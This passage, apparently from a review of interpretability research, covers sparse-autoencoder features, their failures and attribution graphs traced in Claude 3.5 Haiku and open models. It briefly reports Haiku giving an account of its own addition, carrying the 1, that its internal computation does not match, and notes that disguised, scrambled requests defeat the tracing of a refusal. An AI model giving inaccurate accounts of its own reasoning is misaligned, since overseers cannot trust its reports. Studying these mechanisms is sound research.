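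The census counts dictionary entries, not what is active at a given moment. Features inside J-space activate more strongly than average, but in the later part of the range they also activate less often. Gurnee and colleagues add that a high κ is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to belong to J-space, and that a single SAE feature may mix content from inside and outside. The training loss gives a reason to expect such mixtures, since it is lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. A low κ is ambiguous too, because a concept that takes several tokens to express, or that dozens of words express equally well, could score low even though the model can readily talk about it.

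Nor does the census test whether the model uses its low-κ features. For that, researchers have to intervene on particular ones.

### Features that track a state

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names, then picked the features that best separated the two groups in all four categories.

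One of the resulting features is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguishes *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by putting 100 questions about unknown names in each category to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented a birth date for a player who does not exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so they could have disturbed the model in other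 ways. A second test avoided this problem by altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

The experiments also suggest a mechanism involving attention heads that fetch facts from the position of a name. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was famous, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The researchers found these features without training on refusals. They used a dictionary from the base model, before chat training, so chat training appears to have used a signal that was already there. They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, though the effects there and in the larger Gemma model were weaker.

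The two features track whether the model can recall facts about a name, and this state influences whether it answers. But nobody has reported their κ, so they may lie partly in J-space. Another feature, which Ferrando and colleagues found in an earlier Gemma chat model, clearly has a vocabulary, since it raises the probability of words related to the unknown. It is active on reports of undisclosed causes and unexplained events. Its activation just before an answer also helps predict whether the answer will be wrong, with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

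The evidence for content that corresponds to no word is stronger for dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Sparse training should discourage such features, and many researchers suspected that they were artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). When they removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder, it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. The activations themselves must therefore contain something that is present much of the time.

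Some dense features track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the text. Others change their meaning with the context. One pair in the middle of the network separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a language model to classify which of the two topics each completion resembled. It classified 2–5% of completions as unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. The pair's direction may act as a slot for the current topic, in which case no fixed label, whether a token or a sentence, would describe it.

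Features of a third kind lie largely in directions that the unembedding matrix W_U hardly reads. They affect the output through the rescaling just before W_U, which divides the final vector by a measure of its length. Adding length in an unread direction therefore shrinks the rest of the vector. Suppose the part that W_U reads has length 3 and the unread part has length 4. The whole vector then has length 5, and the logits shrink to three fifths of what they would be without the unread part. If two tokens had logits 2 apart, the gap falls to 1.2, and the likelier token's probability drops from 88% to 77%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less certain.

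Sun and colleagues found dense features that behave in this way near the end of the network. Ablating one pair made the model's predictions more certain, and the effect became much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed. These features promote mostly meaningless tokens, so an investigator who looked only at the readout would have dismissed the features as noise.

Dense features also show why the number of features in a dictionary is a poor count of properties. Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs two features to represent both directions along a single line.

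### What activates a feature and what it does

A label drawn from texts describes what activates a feature, but the feature may affect the output quite differently. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, whose effect on the response makes sense to a reader. Choosing a feature only by the texts that activate it can therefore miss the one that produces the desired change.

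Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, describe the two roles with separate lists of tokens. For the output side, they start from the feature's decoder direction v at layer ℓ and follow its effect through all later blocks:

$$s_{\text{value}} = W_U \Big[\prod_{k>\ell} (I + J^k)\Big] v$$

Here J^k is the Jacobian of block k's update, and the identity matrix I represents the part of the signal that passes through the block unchanged. Keeping only the identity matrices gives the logit lens. The remaining terms describe how later blocks respond to the feature. The J-lens averages this kind of product over many contexts, whereas Query Lens applies it to one feature at a time. Lee and colleagues also work backwards from the encoder row to the token embeddings to find which input tokens would activate the feature most.

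They checked the lists against the models' behaviour with two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that appear on a 25-token list. For the output score, they raised the feature's activation after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", took the 25 tokens whose rank rose most, and counted how many were on the list.

| Model | Encoder list: input score | Encoder list: output score | Decoder list: input score | Decoder list: output score |
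|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 39.3% | 2.0% | 26.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 21.8% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 21.7% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 9.4% |

The encoder lists contain a fair number of the tokens that activate a feature but almost none of the tokens it promotes. The decoder lists also contain activating tokens, so the two roles partly overlap. But the decoder lists capture only 9–15% of the promoted tokens, compared with 6–13% for the logit lens. Following the signal through later blocks helps, but a fixed list of tokens is still a poor guide to what a feature does.

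Lee and colleagues suggest that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace, so one feature can affect different layers differently. They fitted a simplified linear map from features to each layer's response and found that maps ending at the same layer overlapped most. But they measured overlap between the spaces that contain the responses, which is better evidence that each layer writes to a characteristic subspace than that it reads from one.

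A feature could still be predictable if it had the same effect every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They took up to 64 contexts in which a feature was active, removed the feature in each, and recorded the change Δ in the logits of all tokens. Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error could not account for the difference. They then compared the changes from n contexts with one another:

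$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

C is near 1 if removing the feature always moves the logits in the same direction and near 0 if the changes are unrelated. When C was low, they checked for other patterns, such as changes confined to a few directions.

Few features had a single consistent effect. Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, the counts were 5 of 7,715 in the standard ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Another 14%, 36% and 30%, respectively, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Hoang and colleagues also selected features that were active whenever the model copied a word, applied a rule from the prompt or translated. Of 239 such cases, three had a single consistent effect and three had effects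 confined to a few directions.

The copying and rule-following features still affect the model's performance. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt had assigned to certain trigger words. Removing nine features of the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine equally active others left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues explain that the features' effects are scattered because the target changes between prompts. A feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

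If that explanation is right, the J-lens should barely detect such features, because their effects largely cancel out when it averages over contexts. They would then be a clear example of content that shapes responses from outside the readout directions, although Hoang and colleagues did not apply the J-lens to them. Their counts also depend on strict criteria. In the ReLU SAE, 4,760 of the 7,715 features fitted none of the patterns they tested for. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

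### What a dictionary leaves out, merges or changes

No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU SAE with 160 active features explained 85% of the variance. This is far more than the J-lens vectors cover in the Claude models, but the SAE uses several times as many vectors, and they are trained to reconstruct activations. Researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter". Earlier work by Gurnee found that SAE reconstruction errors disturb a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size.

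Defenders of SAEs answer that experiments can account for the reconstruction error. When Hoang and colleagues removed the nine features, they added the original error back to the activation, so the fall in accuracy came from the features alone. This makes a positive finding trustworthy, but it does not help if the mechanism under study is in the error. Transcoders, the related networks used to build many attribution graphs, also leave an error.

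The features in a dictionary may not match the model's own. Larger dictionaries often split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and an SAE can divide a curved representation among many features. A feature can also absorb part of another. For example, an SAE could represent "snake" with two active features, one for words that begin with "s" and one for the word itself, but a single direction that combines them incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. If each property contributes a length of 1 and the two directions are perpendicular, the penalty is 2λ for the separate features and 1.41λ for the combined one. The SAE then learns a "snake" feature that includes the initial letter, and the feature for "s" does not activate on that word.

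A reader can't detect this from the label, because the passages that activate the "s" feature still fit it. Anyone who relied on the feature to detect words beginning with "s" would miss "snake" without knowing it. Splitting and absorption also affect the census of J-space, since its percentages depend on how finely the dictionary divides each kind of content. Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to fix these problems. Their smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activation on its own, which favours broad features and penalises gaps in them more heavily.

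Dictionaries also depend on their random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from different initializations, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. A dictionary is therefore one of several possible inventories. Some findings do recur across dictionaries. The known-entity and unknown-entity features appeared in separately trained SAEs for three models, and Sun and colleagues found opposite pairs of dense features across models and SAE designs. Such recurrence is better evidence that a feature belongs to the model than a good label in a single dictionary.

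SAEs are most likely to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When the directions differed realistically in how often they occurred, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally common, so the task is possible. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a language model, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

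### Comparisons with partly random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary that had learned much less would score worse on these measures. They trained SAEs with decoder directions fixed at random values, SAEs with encoders fixed at random values, and "soft-frozen" SAEs, whose decoder directions could move only a limited distance from a random start.

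The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and their automated labels scored 0.87–0.88 on average, compared with 0.90. In a test of whether single features identify concepts such as sentiment or profession, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others, the soft-frozen SAEs scored slightly higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.72. Good scores on these measures therefore do not show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

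How damaging this is depends on how random the baselines were. The soft-frozen directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. At that limit, it has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction that training pulled it towards. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a good deal. The strictly frozen SAEs did worse on several measures. They explained only 58–60% of the variance, and those with a frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7.

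Even so, an SAE with a frozen decoder identified concepts from single features as well as a fully trained SAE did, with both scoring 0.70 at 225 active features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features some will match a given concept by chance.

Another possible reply is that the measures are too noisy to tell good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the most widely used collection of SAE tests. Two of them, TPP and SCR, can give lower scores the longer an SAE trains, and Chanin recommends abandoning both. Most of the others were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants three times each, the top-scoring variant on several tests was different every time.

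However, Korznikov and colleagues did not use TPP or SCR, and noise explains only part of their result. Using an SAE for the same layer of the same model, Chanin estimated the smallest reliable difference between two single runs: 0.016 for automated labels, 0.035 for identifying concepts from a single feature, and 0.004 for the RAVEL score. By this standard, the trained SAEs' lead in labelling is real but small, their lead in identifying concepts could be chance, and they have no lead on RAVEL. The thresholds cover only the noise from repeating a test on a fixed SAE, so differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty. A fairer comparison would use the test that Chanin found most reliable, which draws on 113 datasets instead of five.

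Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. Causal experiments on particular features show what a direction does in the model, regardless of how researchers found it. But Ferrando and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues used only fully trained dictionaries, and a partly random one might also have contained a usable unknown-entity feature. If so, the feature's effect on refusals would still be real, but finding it would not be evidence that the dictionary as a whole lists the model's own components.

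## Attribution graphs: tracing the causes of one response

A dictionary of features lists what a model may represent, but not how the features combine to produce a particular response. Hoang and colleagues found that few features change the output in the same way every time, so researchers have to measure what each one contributes on a given prompt. An attribution graph shows these contributions. Most of its nodes are active features, and each edge gives how much one node contributed to a later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

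### A replacement for the MLP blocks

SAEs are hard to use for tracing causes because they describe an activation, not the computation that follows it. An MLP block lies between one layer's features and the next layer's. Its neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder avoids this problem by using a few active features to predict the block's output from its input.

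Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

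Each column of W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} is the direction that one feature from layer ℓ′ writes into layer ℓ. As with an SAE, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on active features, here summed over all layers.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer. In a comparison of the two designs, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. But the longer Copenhagen graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which is missing from the shorter one. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is inaccurate.

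Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so its answers often differ from the original model's. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, which adds back whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP block's output was (3, 1) and the transcoder predicted (2.8, 1.1), the difference of (0.2, −0.1) enters the graph as an error node. The local replacement model also freezes the attention patterns and the denominators that rescale the vectors, using their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position draws on earlier ones.

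The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

### What an edge measures

With attention and rescaling frozen, the path from one feature to the next is linear. The edge from a source feature s in layer ℓ_s to a target feature t in layer ℓ_t is the source's activation a_s times a weight:

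$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} K_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

Here d_s^ℓ is the direction that the source writes into layer ℓ, and e_t, the target's encoder row, is the direction that the target reads. The matrix K carries the signal between them along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a target add up to its input, and the target activates if this total exceeds its threshold.

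Suppose a source feature is active at 2.0 and its edge has a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.0 to the target's input. A second feature contributes 0.4 and an error node contributes 0.2, for a total of 1.6. Researchers can trace the two features back to their own inputs, but an error node has no incoming edges, so its one eighth of the total remains unexplained.

The unembedding matrix W_U affects only the weights of the last edges, which lead into the output tokens. An edge between two features requires only that the source write in a direction the target reads. Suppose activations have two numbers and the readout directions score only the first. A source that writes (0, 1) scores zero on all of them, but if its signal travels unchanged to a target whose encoder row is (0, 0.5), the weight is still 0.5, as in the example above. A path can therefore run through several features that the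 logit lens cannot identify. The J-lens does take later effects into account, but it would detect the source in this example only if those effects favoured the same tokens in most contexts.

### Pruning, grouping and checking

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total input to its target. In the example, the three inputs have shares of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. Influence along a path is the product of its shares, so if the target supplies half the input to the output token, the first feature's influence through it is about 31%. With all the shares in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

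$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then removes weak edges between them. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features and group those with the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". For example, on a prompt that asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Researchers group the three together because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym.

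An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers inhibit a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. When attention is frozen, agreement on direct edges is almost certain, because the experiment and the edge weight measure nearly the same linear effect. Changes further along the path, particularly in the answer, are more informative.

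In these experiments, setting a feature to zero often changes little, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They also usually choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. A successful test is therefore better evidence for the direction of a feature group's effect than for the size shown in the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, the model reaches this answer by two routes at once. On the first, it works out that the state is Texas: features for Dallas activate features for Texas, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The second is a learned association between the two cities, which appears in the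 graph as direct edges from the Dallas features to "Austin".

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the California features that were active. When they activated those features in the original prompt and inhibited the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required activating the new features more strongly.

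A lens could plausibly have found the intermediate step, "Texas", because it is an ordinary word. The graph also shows the parallel routes and where they meet. The California swap is strong evidence for the two-step route, because it produced a specific new answer that follows only if the model looks up the capital of whichever state is active.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, without using a transcoder. They traced the prompt through the model's own MLP neurons, found 257 influential ones, and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching those in Haiku. Changing the strength of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's first choice of word, and suppressing the Texas neurons again led to other states' capitals. In most of 50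 questions of this type, changing a single neuron replaced the capital with the name of the state. The two-step route therefore does not depend on Anthropic's transcoder or model, although Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for when they chose the 23 neurons.

### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku computes the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately. Some features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and activate a feature for sums near 92. Others respond to the last digits and activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates features for sums that end in 5. The features for sums near 92 and sums that end in 5 together lead Haiku to answer 95.

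Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of each group of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, so the first match could be partly luck. Reversing the 6-plus-9 features spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still had the approximate size but had lost the last digit.

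Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The new graph for the sum contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

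A word list cannot capture what the 6-plus-9 feature represents. The feature's direct effect is to promote numbers that end in 5, so a lens could at best list those numbers, and a feature for adding 7 and 8 would produce the same list. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the feature from ordinary text, they mistook it for one that simply predicts numbers ending in 5, because such a number tends to follow wherever the feature is active.

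The 6-plus-9 feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with a 9-plus-9 feature changed the prediction to 1998.

Intermediate features of this kind are necessary because a feature that simply adds up evidence about each number cannot detect that a sum is 5. Its total input for 1+4 and 2+3 is the same as its total input for 1+3 and 2+4, since both pairs of sums contain the same numbers in the same positions. If it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

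Yet the model may add numbers by a more orderly method than a table of cases. In a review for Neuronpedia in August 2025, which covered replications of the attribution-graph method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors cite evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Transcoders preserve information but not necessarily geometric shapes like this one, and they "shatter" the helix into separate features for particular combinations of digits. Both descriptions conflict with the model's own account of how it adds, because neither includes carrying.

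### How faithful the graphs are

Without error nodes, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To make the test hard, Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The original was an 18-layer research model, and the transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, even a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, so agreement there could well be lower.

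Agreement can be much higher on easier tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the tasks under study rather than varied text.

Two scores measure how much of a graph is unexplained because it comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from something other than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. If a path has three steps and error nodes supply one eighth of the input at each, completeness is 0.875, but the replacement score is only 0.875³, or 0.67. In one example from the 18-layer model, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the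 replacement score fell to 0.37.

Pruning removes more of the explanation. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. The simplified diagrams in the case studies leave out still more, and Ameisen and colleagues did not score them.

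None of these scores shows that the original model uses the same mechanism. The local replacement model matches the original's output by construction. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that agreement on one input is weak evidence anyway, because two very different functions can have the same value at one point. A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the changes.

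They also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph showed. The rank correlation was 0.72, so a graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. It is less reliable for the size of an effect and for long chains of steps.

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, informally estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, so they are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not of how common such mechanisms are.

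### Explaining where the model attends

Because an attribution graph freezes attention, it shows what information moved between positions but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it leaves out the main thing to explain, which is why the model attended to that word. For many prompts, this omission makes the graph almost useless.

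Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer it. An attention head decides where to look by computing a score from two activations, the query x_q at the current position and the key x_k at an earlier one. If each activation is a sum of SAE features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

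$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms from biases and errors}$$

Here a_i and b_j are the feature activations at the two positions, and v_i and v_j are the feature directions. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to each edge, to tell which scores matter.

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the "Sally" position, only where these heads compute their scores, made the model predict common aunts' names instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the original graph showed only that the model had copied "B" from the list of options. The extended graph showed heads attending to features that mark a correct answer, but most of how those features became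 active on "1945" remained unexplained, inside error nodes.

In a third case, Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and another does so when it doesn't. Both groups carry much the same banana features, and the answer depends on which group carries them, so a readout of those features alone would not reveal it. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to distinguish correct from incorrect sums. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

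For this extension, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs at every layer instead of transcoders, which limits each edge to one layer of attention heads. The path through an MLP block is then no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only very close to the prompt in question. The scores are also calculated separately for each position, although positions compete for attention. A head may attend to one word mainly because something suppresses its attention to another, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand.

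Other groups are trying to make attention easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention blocks with a sparse approximation called Lorsa. In a two-layer model, Lorsa and transcoders together recovered the mechanism behind the "Aunt Sally" type of prediction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers such graphs for Qwen3 1.7B and lists the feature pairs that caused each attention node to attend where it did.

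*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the language model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. When the retrained model gave "small" as the opposite of "large", five connections carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer. Such graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

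### Suppressed features and error nodes

A graph normally includes only active features, but a response can also depend on a feature that has been suppressed. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents a fact about a name it half recognises, it does so because the "can't answer" features are suppressed, and these have no node in the graph. Researchers who suspect that such features matter can add them by hand. Lindsey and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as the invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that become active when a single other feature is ablated, which would not require a matching prompt.

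Error nodes sometimes block the analysis. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled spelling and mixed capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace which part of the request had caused the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text like this in training. Other attempts to disguise a request are likely to have the same effect, so the graphs will probably explain little in some of the cases where an explanation would be most useful.

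Larger dictionaries reduce the error, with diminishing returns. In a GPT-2 test described in Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review, training the transcoder to match the model's final output brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement model did not account for more of how the original produces its output. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

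### Reading graphs automatically

Grouping features by hand is slow and subjective, but individual features are often too narrow to use on their own. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all 12. Features are also redundant. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ablated features one at a time in two small open models and found that most had no effect. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of only 185 features per graph had a measurable effect.

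*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) automates the grouping. For each graph, a language model writes a few related prompts, and fixed rules then sort the features by the words on which they are active. For example, a feature that is always active on "Texas" joins the Texas group, while one active just before the word "capital" joins a group that promotes that word. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, this method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A graph labelled by hand used 21 features and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

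Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states. The automatic groups for the Dallas prompt worked for 40 states, the hand-made ones for 38, and random features for none. Choosing the most influential features without regard to their meaning worked for at most six. This is good evidence that the groups capture something the model uses. Birardi and Paulo did try several combinations of groups and strengths for each state and count the best result, but they gave the random features the same advantage.

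The method works less well on some other questions. Across all pairs of entities, the swaps succeeded in 73% of cases for state capitals and 78% for book authors, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. The rules also rely on words that texts share, so a feature like the one for adding 6 and 9 would be hard to name with them, because it is active on many texts that have no word in common.

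### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains how the model computed 36+59 but doesn't show how it adds in general. The transcoder offers a partial way to generalise. When one feature influences another at the same position through the residual stream alone, the weight between them doesn't depend on the prompt, so in principle these weights form a map that is valid for all prompts.

Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found many such pairs even among the largest weights in the 18-layer model. Limiting the map to features that are active on two-digit addition made most of the connections understandable. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together also removes much of the noise, but it can discard real inhibition,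 because a feature that always silences another is never active at the same time as it.

### Tracing the model's own units

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a 2-million-feature transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, and over 3,800 hours for a larger one on Gemma 2 9B. Oskin accepts that trained explainers find meaningful features, but makes the more basic objection that each explainer is a second model, which researchers have to understand before they can use it to understand the first.

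The known defects of transcoders partly support his view. A reader could easily mistake the "shattered" helix and the hidden exchange between the Copenhagen and Denmark features for facts about the language model, when they are facts about the transcoder. Intervention tests catch some of these errors, but they rarely cover a whole graph.

Oskin instead uses the language model's own components: individual MLP neurons and individual channels of attention heads. Each component raises or lowers the score of the predicted token, and these contributions sum to a net contribution. In the small 12-layer model that he trained, the negative contributions were typically 20 times as large as the net contribution, so the positive and negative contributions almost entirely cancelled.

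A prediction can therefore seem to depend on a few components or on thousands, depending on how one counts. Suppose two components contribute 6 and 3, a thousand others contribute 0.01 each and another thousand contribute −0.01 each. The small contributions cancel, so the net total is 9, all of it from the two large components. The sum of the absolute values is 29, and 90% of that takes 1,712 components. In Oskin's model, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net score, while 90% of the absolute total took 23,971. Pruning of attribution graphs also uses absolute values, so two inputs that cancel each other can both count as influential.

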